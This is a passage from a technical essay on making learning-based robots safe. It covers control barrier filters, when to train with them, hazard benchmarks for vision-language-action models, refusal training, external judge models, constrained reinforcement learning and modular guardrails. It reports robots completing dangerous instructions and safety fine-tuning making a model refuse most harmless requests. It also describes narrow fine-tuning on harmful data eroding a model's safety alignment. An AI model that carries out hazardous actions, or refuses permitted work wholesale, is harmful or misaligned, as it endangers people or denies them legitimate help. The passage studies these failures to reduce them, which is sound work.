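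People are harder to avoid than walls because they move. If a worker 0.7 m away walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, *h* falls at 1.6 m/s even if the robot stands still. To satisfy the condition, the robot would have to reverse at 1.4 m/s immediately, which its motors can't do. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) lists this among the weaknesses of control barrier functions, which don't guarantee a correction within the machine's limits. Engineers have to choose *h* so that the filter reacts while the robot can still make the correction, and they need a backup for when it can't.

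The computer also updates its commands in steps, whereas the condition assumes continuous control. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a robot whose velocity the software sets directly, the guarantee still holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. This problem is minor compared with half-second-old camera data.

### Adding a filter to a finished model

The filter's formula needs distances, but the cameras supply images, so adding a filter to a VLA requires a way to obtain those distances. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS to do this. A vision-language model uses the instruction and images of the scene to identify the object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates that object with depth cameras and wraps it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid covers the gripper, and *h* measures the gap between the two.

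Hu and colleagues added this filter to π0.5, an existing VLA, without retraining it. In 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it had to pick up. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, yet 31% of episodes included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to perception, which sometimes picked the wrong object or underestimated its size, and to the rest of the arm, which the filter didn't cover.

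The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the wrist and forearm too and tracks the obstacle as it moves. Across six kinds of obstacle motion, it reduced collisions with the same VLA from 65.6% to 27.3% of simulated episodes, with little change in task success. The count is strict, since moving the obstacle by more than a millimetre counts as a collision. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

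Agarwal also measured how much the filter's protection depends on knowing where the obstacle is. When the obstacle was 25 mm from its estimated position, the filter kept 82% of its benefit. At 50 mm, it kept only 28%. Even when the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and position, which no real robot has, the arm collided in 18% of the episodes in one test. This may be partly because the software carries out the VLA's original action when it finds no safe one. That is acceptable in a research prototype, but in a product the arm should stop.

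These filters make collisions much rarer, but they don't address the danger of the solvent next to the heater, and their reliability is far below what the risk ratings require for protecting people.

A filter added after training can also cause the model to make mistakes. A VLA learns largely by imitating recordings of people doing the task, and a filter can push the robot into positions that appear in none of them. Hu and colleagues observed arms that avoided the obstacle by rising unusually high and then moved erratically. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, a version of the filter prevented about 58 collisions per 100 episodes. The robot went on to complete the task safely in about 38 of those 58 episodes, but in the other 20 it avoided the obstacle and never finished.

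### Braking without leaving the path

How much a late filter disrupts the model depends on what the filter changes. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters on a robot arm that sorts red blocks while a person takes green blocks from the same table. One was a control barrier filter from earlier work by Singletary and others on robots that prepare food. The other slows or stops the arm but never moves it off its intended path. To decide when to brake, this second filter calculates everywhere the person could reach in the next moments and checks that the arm can stop in time.

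The team added both filters after training. The arm finished the task in 43% of trials with the barrier filter and in 80% with the braking filter. Without a filter, it finished in 77%, but all of those trials included a safety violation. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions from which the model struggled to recover. In simulation, the difference between the filters was larger, with average success rates of 4% for the barrier filter and 69% for the braking filter.

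So a team can add a filter late without losing performance, at least on tasks like these. This works only if slowing the robot doesn't give the model inputs unlike its training data. Römer and colleagues gave their real-world models camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so the inputs from a slowed arm still resembled the training data. Leaving out speeds is common in recent models, but a team has to make that choice before training. The hazard also has to go away by itself, as when a person moves their hand off the table. If the robot brakes for a shelf in its path, it will stay stopped forever.

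### Stuck or going in circles

A filter that steers a robot around obstacles can also leave it stuck. Suppose the robot's destination lies directly behind a round pillar. The controller steers it straight ahead, and the filter removes the part of the motion that would hit the pillar. In this case that is all of the motion, so the robot stops safely but never reaches its destination.

The stopping point hardly matters if the slightest nudge sends the robot around the pillar, but it can also attract robots from nearby. This happens, for example, when a pillar with a radius of 1 m has its centre 2 m from the destination and the controller corrects sideways errors more than three times as strongly as forward ones. The controller then pulls a robot that has started to slip past the pillar back to the centre line, so every robot that approaches from roughly that direction gets stuck in the same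 place.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study how to remove such traps. They note that adding a filter to a controller that always reaches its goal can make the robot get stuck, circle endlessly, or drift off without limit. With a round obstacle and the simple controllers they use, at least one false resting point is unavoidable. A designer can at best make it unstable, so that the robot doesn't stay there.

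The method starts with a working controller and filter and adjusts them together. It simulates many trips from different starting points, measures how far the robot stays from its goal, and changes the controller's gains, *α*, and the weights the filter gives to different corrections. The shape of the safe set stays the same. In a simulated area with five obstacles, the original controller and filter had three stable false resting points. After the adjustment, only unstable ones remained, and the robot reached its goal from every sampled starting point.

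This late repair worked, but the problem was easy because it involved only a point moving on a plane under a controller with a few adjustable parameters. Nobody can analyse a VLA's resting points in this way. An engineer can still watch for the symptom, which is a robot standing still or circling while its filter is active, and make the robot stop and ask for help.

### Why a perfect filter need not cost performance

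Another approach is to let the model learn with the filter running. Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. A common worry is that the filter limits what the model can try and so makes it worse at its task.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that this doesn't have to happen. The proof uses the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. Inside that set, a perfect filter replaces every action that could take the robot out of it and leaves every other action alone. Anything a model does through the filter is safe, so a filtered model can't do better than the best safe model. But the best safe model could also run through the filter unchanged, because the filter never replaces a safe action. The highest achievable reward is therefore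 the same for a filtered model as for the best safe model without a filter.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists, and the robot runs with it in both training and use.
- Every training episode starts in a state from which the robot can stay safe.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the robot's surroundings follow rules that change over time.
- The learning method would also find the best behaviour without a filter.

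The result applies to the end of training, however long that takes. The comparison is with the best safe behaviour, and unsafe behaviour may still score higher.

The assumption that the filter is perfect is the hardest to meet, and the wall filter doesn't meet it. At 0.7 m, it limits the robot to 0.2 m/s, but a robot that can brake at 3 m/s² could drive at 1.1 m/s and still stop at the line. A filter this cautious can slow a robot down no matter how well the model learns to work with it.

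Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two filters they had trained beforehand. The first simulates each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and allows the action only if the car ends up safe. With this filter, the car never violated a constraint during training. It scored clearly higher than cars trained without a filter on one of the two tasks, and at least as well on the other. The second filter relied on a learned estimate of which states are safe and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. None of the comparison cars had a filter added after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with a filter is better than adding one later.

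### Training with the filter and keeping it

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made that comparison with a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its permitted space. Their filter uses a model of the drone to check that a safe path exists from each new state. One group of models trained without the filter and used it only in the final test. Another group trained with it, started each episode in a safe state, and lost reward whenever the filter had to correct them. The researchers say these training changes would work with other filters too.

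In simulation, models trained with the filter scored 214 out of 250 on average, against 200 for models that got the filter only after training. But models that were penalized during training for breaking the limits scored 210 with a late filter, so most of the difference disappeared. Results were similar with a real drone, where training with the filter raised the score by 20% over the plain baseline but by only about 1.5% over the one with penalties. For steady flight along a known path, adding the filter late seems to work almost as well, provided the model has already learned to stay within the limits.

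*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Two four-legged robots face each other on a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field, or causes a collision, so its opponent can win by luring it into a mistake.

Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), has two stages. First, the robot learns a filter by playing against an opponent that only tries to make it fail. It then learns the game with this filter on and keeps the same filter for the real matches. The paper also has a theorem, similar to the one by Oh and colleagues, that with perfect filters, training can reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, as long as the opponent also plays safely.

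Wu and colleagues compared S2C with eight alternatives. Four used existing methods to teach safety during training. One ended the game at a violation, one subtracted reward for it, and two held violations to a budget. The other four were the same models with S2C's filter added after training. All of them used the same learning algorithm, network and training schedule. Each arrow in the table shows the effect of adding the filter after training. In the second game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

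| Training method | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter (S2C) | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Fixed violation budget | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
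| Budget with adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

With equal roles, the late filter brought two of the four methods to about the same safety as S2C but did little to improve their win rates. Wu and colleagues explain that these models keep proposing unsafe moves, so the filter keeps interrupting them. In the attack-and-defence game, the models trained by ending the game at a violation won 22 percentage points fewer games with the late filter and became no safer.

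The researchers also measured exploitability, defined here as wins minus losses, as a share of games, for the strongest opponent in the pool. It was 0.11 against S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the others. A stronger opponent from outside the pool might do better.

In the hardware trials, a robot using each method played a human for ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. S2C succeeded in 70% of rounds in both roles, while the best alternative succeeded in 50% as attacker and 60% as defender. With so few rounds, the gap could easily be due to chance. The trials also left out the models with a late filter. S2C broke a safety rule in two rounds as attacker and one as defender, so its filter is far from the perfect one in the theorem.

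The drone and the game robots differ mainly in how often the filter matters. The drone follows a fixed route and can learn where the limits are. Opponents constantly push the game robots towards their limits, so the robots have to plan for the filter's corrections. The warehouse robot is probably closer to the drone in an empty aisle and closer to the game robots at shift change, although the people around it aren't working against it.

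### Training with the filter and removing it

The robot could also train with a filter and then work without one. This would suit a humanoid, whose noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a filter hard to run. Yang and colleagues tried this with CBF-RL, which uses a control barrier filter during training and adds a two-part reward term. One part penalises the model when its proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and the other penalises it more the further the proposed action is from the corrected one. This is meant to teach the model to propose actions that need no correction.

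They first tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Models that trained with only the filter did very badly without it, even worse than models that had never had one, because they had learned to rely on it. The drone models' average score also fell without the filter, from 214 to 31. A heavier penalty for corrections prevented this drop, but the drone still broke its limits.

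With the safety reward, the model performed much better without the filter, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. If the plan is to remove the filter, it is unclear how much training with one helps. Training with the safety reward alone gave a success rate of 91.9%, and the difference from the 92.7% achieved with both could be due to chance. Training with the filter seems to help more when the motion is unpredictable. With random disturbances added, the success rates were 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the reward alone.

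The bottom row has no result for a filter added only at deployment. Without that result, the study can't show how much of the 99% comes from training with the filter rather than just having one.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with the filter and safety reward and tested it without the filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, sensing them only through its joints and movements. These included steps 0.3 m high, where a robot trained without the CBF-RL changes caught its feet and stumbled.

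The demonstration is impressive, but the paper doesn't report how many attempts the robot made or how often it failed. For the stairs, the researchers had also changed how training rewarded lifting the feet, so the barrier function may not fully explain the result. Learned safe behavior is useful, but where a mistake could injure someone, the robot also needs a separate mechanism that can overrule the model.

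### Early training or matching training

| Study | Filter only at deployment | Filter in training and kept | Filter in training and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Agarwal | Yes | No | No |
| Römer and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
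| Wu and colleagues | Yes, in simulation | Yes | No |

Wu and colleagues found that models trained with the filter from the start beat those that got it only at the end. This comparison tests whether training with the filter helps, not whether a project should acquire it early. A company whose robot has been in use for three years could still add a filter, retrain the model with it, and deploy both together.

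None of these studies tested such late retraining on a learned model, though it would be easy to do in simulation. Researchers could take one of the finished models from the touchdown game, switch on the filter, continue training, and measure how much of the gap to S2C closes. The theory gives some reason for optimism, since the result from Oh and colleagues doesn't depend on what the model learned beforehand. Chen and colleagues also improved an existing controller by adjusting it together with its filter. But a large neural network may retain earlier behavior that the theorem's ideal learner would not.

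If late retraining works as well, the reasons to start early are cost and what happens during training, most clearly accidents. In the drone simulations, the baseline models broke the limits in 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for models trained with the filter. These violations do no damage in a simulator, but a team that trains on physical robots needs the filter before the first session because later retraining can't repair a broken arm.

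The other reason is data, which may matter more for a VLA. A model that learns by imitation copies recordings, so it can't simply practise with the filter. Römer and colleagues point out that today's large datasets were recorded without such a filter. Hu and colleagues suggest adding training data from the unusual positions a filter pushes the robot into. If the warehouse team's operators run a filter while recording their demonstrations, they get some of this data at almost no extra cost. If the team adds the filter after recording ten thousand demonstrations, it has to pay for new ones to get it.

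However, a model that trains with a filter learns to work with that particular filter. If the team later moves a sensor, changes *α*, or widens the margin around people, the model no longer matches the filter exactly and may need retraining anyway. A start-up still changing its robot every month would do better to run a simple filter for protection and postpone the expensive joint training until the hardware and limits have settled.

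## Teaching the robot's model what is unsafe

A filter that only checks distances won't stop the warehouse robot from leaving solvent next to a heater. Some part of the system has to recognise both objects and identify the danger of putting them together. The VLA is the obvious place for that knowledge, because part of it has already learned about solvents and heaters from internet data.

### How a VLA is made

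A vision-language-action (VLA) model has an image encoder, a language model, and a decoder that turns the language model's output into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train these parts in stages and can build in safety at each stage.

| Stage | What the model learns from | How safety can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language pretraining | Images, captions and text from the web | Choice of data, and training to decline harmful requests |
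| Robot fine-tuning | Recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person at the controls | Recordings in which the robot declines or recovers |
| Preference or reinforcement training | Comparisons between attempts, or rewards for results | Penalties or limits for harm |

Recent VLAs build on openly available language models, so for most robotics teams the first stage is choosing a model that someone else trained. The second stage can use very large datasets, such as Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The third stage is newer for robots.

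Robot fine-tuning normally uses behaviour cloning, which means copying the demonstrator. At each moment *t*, the model sees the instruction *l* and the observations *o* so far, and it gives a probability π to the action *a* that the demonstrator took. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = −Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *l*)

*L* falls whenever the model gives the demonstrated action a higher probability, regardless of what the action leads to. If every recording shows a completed task, the model learns only to carry out instructions. A robot that has practised putting a phone on a tray may then put one on a hot stove if told to.

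### The same movement, safe and unsafe

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using simulated tasks in matched versions that need nearly the same movements. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one version and on a stovetop in the other. If a robot manages the first but not the second, clumsiness is a less likely explanation.

The full set has 51 dangerous scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical hazards. For the main experiment, the team used ten pairs of tasks and fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 recordings of only the safe versions. They then ran 300 trials of each task, half with the dangerous version.

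They also recorded how far the robot got. A trial counts as "committed" once the robot reaches a position from which the harm is imminent, even if it then drops the object. Averaged over the ten tasks, the results were:

| Model | Completed the safe task | Completed the dangerous task | Committed to the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
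| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The models barely distinguished between the safe and dangerous versions of a task, and the most capable model did the most dangerous things. Early in training, the models rarely completed either version. As they got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones, which Chen and colleagues call hazard amplification. The name overstates the effect a little, because the robot has only become able to do what people tell it.

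The commitment figures matter because a robot can appear careful when it is only clumsy. When the task was to insert something into an electrical outlet, NORA completed the dangerous version slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed to it far more often (62% against 46%). In *ManiGuard* (2026), another set of manipulation tests, between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety of models with no extra training on its tasks came from trials in which the robot never engaged with an object.

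The dangerous versions in HazardArena usually have a dangerous instruction, such as "Place the phone onto the cooktop," so a model could do well by learning which instructions sound dangerous. That may not help with the solvent in the warehouse, where somebody might just say "put that down" and the danger would come from a heater that nobody mentioned. Other tests come closer to the warehouse case, though they evaluate plans rather than movements. *SafeStage* (2026) describes one, IS-Bench, which checks whether a model planning household tasks notices a risk and adds a step to deal with it.

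### Recordings of refusals

Chen and colleagues first tried adding the missing examples. For each dangerous instruction, a program generated recordings in which the robot starts the harmless part of the task, approaches the work area, and returns to its resting position before doing anything dangerous. The team mixed these with the safe demonstrations in equal numbers and fine-tuned two of the models on the mixture.

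| Model | Training | Completed the safe task | Completed the dangerous task | Committed to the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

This is a large effect, and the models lost none of their ability at the safe tasks, although they weren't very good at those to begin with. A robot that fails at about two thirds of its permitted tasks isn't ready for customers, and nobody knows whether one that is ready could learn to refuse unsafe tasks without getting worse at safe ones.

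Most of the remaining failures were in pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned to recognise surface patterns. The refusal recordings also seem to have covered the same kinds of hazard as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle hazards that nobody thought to include.

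The team repeated the comparison with π0 on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. They used a soft mannequin in place of the baby, a disconnected power strip and an unlit cigarette.

| Task | Safe version, before refusals | Dangerous version, before | Safe version, after refusals | Dangerous version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
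| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |

These percentages count only completed tasks, so they don't show how often the arm began something dangerous and then failed. Even with no completions in 100 trials, the true completion rate could be as high as about 3%. That could be a very useful improvement for a robot that might get a dangerous instruction once a month, but it falls far short of the reliability that the machinery standards require of a safety function.

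Refusal training can also make a model too cautious. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which one kind of safety fine-tuning raised the share of harmless requests a model refused from 21% to 95%. The robots in HazardArena avoided this, perhaps because half of their training data showed them doing safe tasks that were very similar to the unsafe ones.

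### A judge outside the model

The second remedy left the VLA unchanged and added a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to check whether the next step could cause harm. The model's inputs were a camera image, the instruction and a short label for the planned action. If it flagged the step as harmful, the software held the arm still. The software ran this check at the start of a task and about every 20 control steps after that.

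| Hazard | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The judge allowed the robot to throw away valuables because it didn't classify this as harmful. Its instructions may be partly responsible, because they mentioned "harm" but not property. A developer could easily add a sentence about wallets and rings, though Chen and colleagues don't report trying it. Property was also a weak point in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*. After safety fine-tuning, the model refused 97% of requests that would harm people, but only 64% of those that would harm property and 59% of those that would harm the robot.

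The false alarms are a bigger practical problem than they look. Suppose the warehouse staff give their robot 1,000 instructions a day and one of them is dangerous. At the average rates, the judge would have about a three in four chance of catching the dangerous one. It would also stop about 100 harmless jobs a day, so the staff would probably switch it off within a week.

Each verdict from this judge took about 3 seconds, in which the warehouse robot can drive 3 m. Smaller versions took 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. The robot doesn't wait for each verdict, because its software reuses the last one until a new one arrives. The delay is acceptable for deciding whether to put solvent near a heater, as long as the software sends the query early enough, but the judge would be too slow to help when a person steps out from behind a shelf.

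Most of the judge's success came from the text. A smaller version given only the text caught every dangerous case but also stopped 30% of the harmless ones. Adding the image halved the false alarms but let 13% of the dangerous cases through. With the image alone, the smaller judge classified every case as dangerous, and the larger one caught only 24% of the dangerous cases. These results strengthen the suspicion that a heater nobody mentions would be much harder to catch than a dangerous instruction.

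### How late is late?

Both remedies come after pretraining, and neither seems to take much effort or computing power. A program made the refusal recordings, and the judge needed no training. The team trained VLA-Adapter on two data-centre processors and π0 on four, with the same settings and number of training steps whether or not the data included refusals. Refusals should have been much harder to add if the difficulty rose steeply with every stage of a VLA's development.

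But the models learned the refusals at the same time as the tasks, not after the robot was finished. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can be left until fine-tuning, which is still well before deployment. A company could repeat the fine-tuning later with refusals included, though the retesting may cost more than the training.

The remedies also depend on earlier work. The language model's developers had already taught it what a fork and a socket are. Chen and colleagues had to list the hazards, build 75 new virtual objects, and define for each task the point at which harm becomes imminent. The warehouse team would get much of its list of hazards from its hazard analysis. Without that analysis, the team wouldn't know which refusals to record.

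### Training under a safety limit

Refusals suit instructions that the robot shouldn't carry out at all, but many hazards arise during acceptable jobs. A robot might knock a bottle off a shelf while reaching for a box, for example. Reinforcement learning can address these hazards by penalizing the robot for each bit of damage as well as rewarding it for finishing the job.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to a VLA that fetches objects in simulated homes. Their robot gets a cost of 1 for each time step in which it hits something that could damage it, and a further cost of 1 or 2 when it disturbs objects that have nothing to do with the task. Training then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward *R* whose expected cost *C* stays below a limit *b*. In practice, the software maximises

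*R* − *λ*(*C* − *b*)

and adjusts *λ* as it goes. If the robot exceeds the limit, *λ* rises and damage becomes more expensive. If the robot stays well below it, *λ* falls and the task matters more.

The researchers compared this with FLaRe, an earlier method that rewards only task success. On the hardest task, finding an object in another room and picking it up, the robot's average collision score fell from 41.4 to 7.9 per attempt, and success rose slightly, from 60.5% to 63.7%. A version with a fixed penalty did worse, with a collision score of 16.2 and 45% success. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues cut the score for safety violations by 84%, according to the published version of the paper.

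An average cost of 7.9 still means several time steps of damaging contact per trip. The method permits this, because *b* limits the average and the team didn't set it to zero. They also tried different limits on a simpler task, finding an object without picking it up:

| Limit, as a share of FLaRe's cost | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 82.2% | 1.2 |

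Going from 50% to 20% had almost no effect on success. The next step reduced success by about 4 points, to the same level as FLaRe's. So safety could be improved a good deal here before success dropped noticeably.

In *ShieldVLA*, a successor from September 2026, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that SafeVLA makes the robot too timid because it applies its penalty even when the robot is nowhere near a hazard. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. The robot learns only from the task reward while the critic estimates that it can, and otherwise learns only how to get back to safety.

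They tested this in five simulated environments and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation. In three of them, the success rates were:

| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in homes | 45% | 59% | 68% |
| Fetching in homes | 15% | 34% | 49% |
| Reaching past an obstacle | 10% | 34% | 45% |

The paper's summary gives an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but the five results in the paper average about 47%. More than half of the attempts at the two manipulation tasks still failed or included a violation.

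Training the critic requires a danger score for each camera image, and labelling images by hand would take a long time. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model score the images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, then calibrated the scores with one safe-or-unsafe label for each attempt. In one environment, eight processors scored 25,600 images in about 26 minutes, or roughly 3.5 processor-hours. That is little computing time, but it doesn't include the reinforcement learning itself, which needs a simulator where the robot can have thousands of accidents. SafeVLA drew on 150,000 simulated houses. A warehouse company would need a simulated warehouse with its own shelves, boxes and people. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to reduce this burden by training the robot inside a learned video model that predicts the result of each action.

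Neither SafeVLA nor ShieldVLA was tested on a physical robot. Changes in appearance alone can weaken the effect of the training. When the researchers changed the colours in the simulated homes, SafeVLA's collision cost on the hardest task rose from 7.9 to 14.5. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests ways of choosing actions with SafeVLA's models, points out that a cost can be low simply because the attempt ended before the robot got anywhere.

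### Does later training undo it?

If a model can learn safety at several stages of training, it can presumably also lose it at a later stage. A robotics company fine-tunes its model again for each new gripper, customer and task. If each round removes some of what the model learned about safety, starting early would help less than it seems to.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model with safety training, on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about faces. They then asked it about unrelated pictures. Another model rated the harmfulness of the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100. The average was about 1 before fine-tuning and 71 afterward. With text questions alone it reached 41, so a team that tested only with text would have missed much of the damage.

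They report that the score reached 39 even when only a tenth of the training data was harmful. They give the same figure, to the second decimal and with the same margin of error, for a different experiment that used a smaller update and only harmful data, so one of the two may be a mistake. Further training on harmless examples repaired much of the damage, but not all.

The model in this experiment answered questions and didn't control a robot, and the researchers deliberately chose harmful data. A few thousand recordings of a robot packing boxes are very different from that data, and the experiment doesn't show that training on them would make a model less safe.

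The closest evidence for robots concerns a loss of general ability, not of refusal. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Actions as Language* that learning to produce movements often weakens a vision-language model's reasoning and its understanding of images, because robot data differs so much from the model's original training data. They describe the movements in ordinary words so that fine-tuning has to change less of the model. A robot that understands less of what it sees will presumably miss more hazards.

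Chen and colleagues suspect that learning to act suppresses safety knowledge the model already has. They point out that their judge recognised electrical hazards perfectly, while the VLAs failed to avoid them. But the judge was a different and much larger model than those inside the VLAs, so the comparison can't show that the VLAs ever had this knowledge.

The refusals may also never have applied to actions in the first place. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* compared ordinary questions about a picture with requests to mark something in it, which is closer to what a robot has to do. In one test, before any extra training, the model refused 78% of harmful requests phrased as questions but only 10% of those that asked it to mark something. It had learned to refuse harmful questions, but this didn't carry over to marking requests, even though no later training had weakened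 its refusals. Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for marking requests to 97%.

Testing the same language model on the same hazards before and after robot training would help distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, it is sensible under either explanation for a team to keep its refusal recordings, mix them into every new round of fine-tuning, and repeat the safety tests each time. This work is ongoing, so a team that starts early has to do it for longer.

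### Inside the model or outside it

Many researchers don't want to rely on the model for safety at all. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a robot needs separate safety modules that its main model cannot bypass. A decision gate checks plans before the robot starts and can reject them or ask the user to clarify. An action gate checks each movement and can change or block it, for instance with a control barrier function. The modules should share no parameters with the main model and as little training data as possible, so that they don't make the same mistakes.

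Their strongest reason is that training makes a model likely to behave well but can't guarantee it. However well a company trains its VLA, the robot will eventually meet something unlike its training data, and if the VLA then proposes a dangerous action, nothing will stop the robot from carrying it out. Hu and colleagues make the same criticism of SafeVLA, whose limits hold on average but aren't guaranteed at any given moment. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, writing that real robots will need external protection, such as physical barriers or filters, in addition to their method.

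The best argument for putting safety inside the model is that an outside module can't prevent a hazard it can't recognize. To catch the solvent, the decision gate needs about as much world knowledge as the VLA, so it will probably be another large neural network with its own blind spots and delays, like the judge in HazardArena. Refusal training adds no such delay. A robot whose own model makes good decisions also needs fewer interruptions, as the touchdown game showed.

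Kim and colleagues accept part of this. They concede that a gate built from a large model may share training data with the VLA, so the two can fail together, and that it may be slow. They would let the action gate make cautious adjustments while the decision gate is still processing. They also want the gates to work together. In their example, a child walks towards the path of a robot carrying a hot pan. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. Instead, the monitoring software widens the distance that the action gate enforces around the child from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the robot slows down, goes around, and puts the pan somewhere further away. The example is persuasive, but it's a thought experiment, and the paper has no trials that show how often such a system would get this right.

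At least one paper, *SafeLoop* (2026), makes a direct comparison. It wraps a finished VLA in software that detects risky situations and moves the robot out of them. Over 24 simulated tasks, the wrapped model succeeded 59.6% of the time, against 53.9% for a baseline trained with reinforcement learning. Hazards involving the robot's body occurred in 5.2% of attempts, against 7.0% for the baseline, and hazards involving objects in 6.8%, against 9.1%. This supports the outside view a little, although the wrapper's developers ran the comparison, and a better training method might reverse the result.

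The claim that engineers can verify a separate module on its own is much stronger for a gate built from a laser scanner and a safety controller than for one that uses a neural network to decide whether a can contains solvent. The scanner and controller have known failure rates, but the network does not. Running the network as a separate module makes it easier to test but does not verify it.

The claim about updates is stronger. If the warehouse robot throws away somebody's wallet, the company can rewrite the judge's instructions that afternoon and test them on a few thousand saved images. To correct the VLA itself, the company has to produce new recordings, retrain the model, and check that the robot can still pack boxes. The case for a separate module is very strong for physical hazards but rests mostly on convenience for semantic ones, where a team would benefit from both training the model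 and checking it from outside.

But a judge is easy to add only if the robot's model outputs a description of what the robot is about to do. In HazardArena, the judge received a label for the planned action, such as "insert" or "pour". Kim and colleagues likewise want their monitors to read explicit plans and commands instead of a model's internal signals. Some VLAs turn images straight into motor commands without producing an explicit plan. A company that picks one of those can still add a judge later, but the judge will have to infer the planned action from the arm's movements, and by then the can may already be next to the heater.

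## Retrofitting machines already in use

When a company discovers a hazard after deployment, its machines are already working among people, so it has to limit the danger before it knows the cause. Suppose that at two sites, a warehouse robot has set a box down on the hand of a worker who was tidying the same shelf, and the company has a thousand of these robots in use. It could work in this order:

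| Step | What the company does | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict | Keeps the robots away from shelves where people are working | Another injury despite the restriction, or staff who ignore it |
| 2. Diagnose | Replays the robots' logs | Nobody can reproduce the event |
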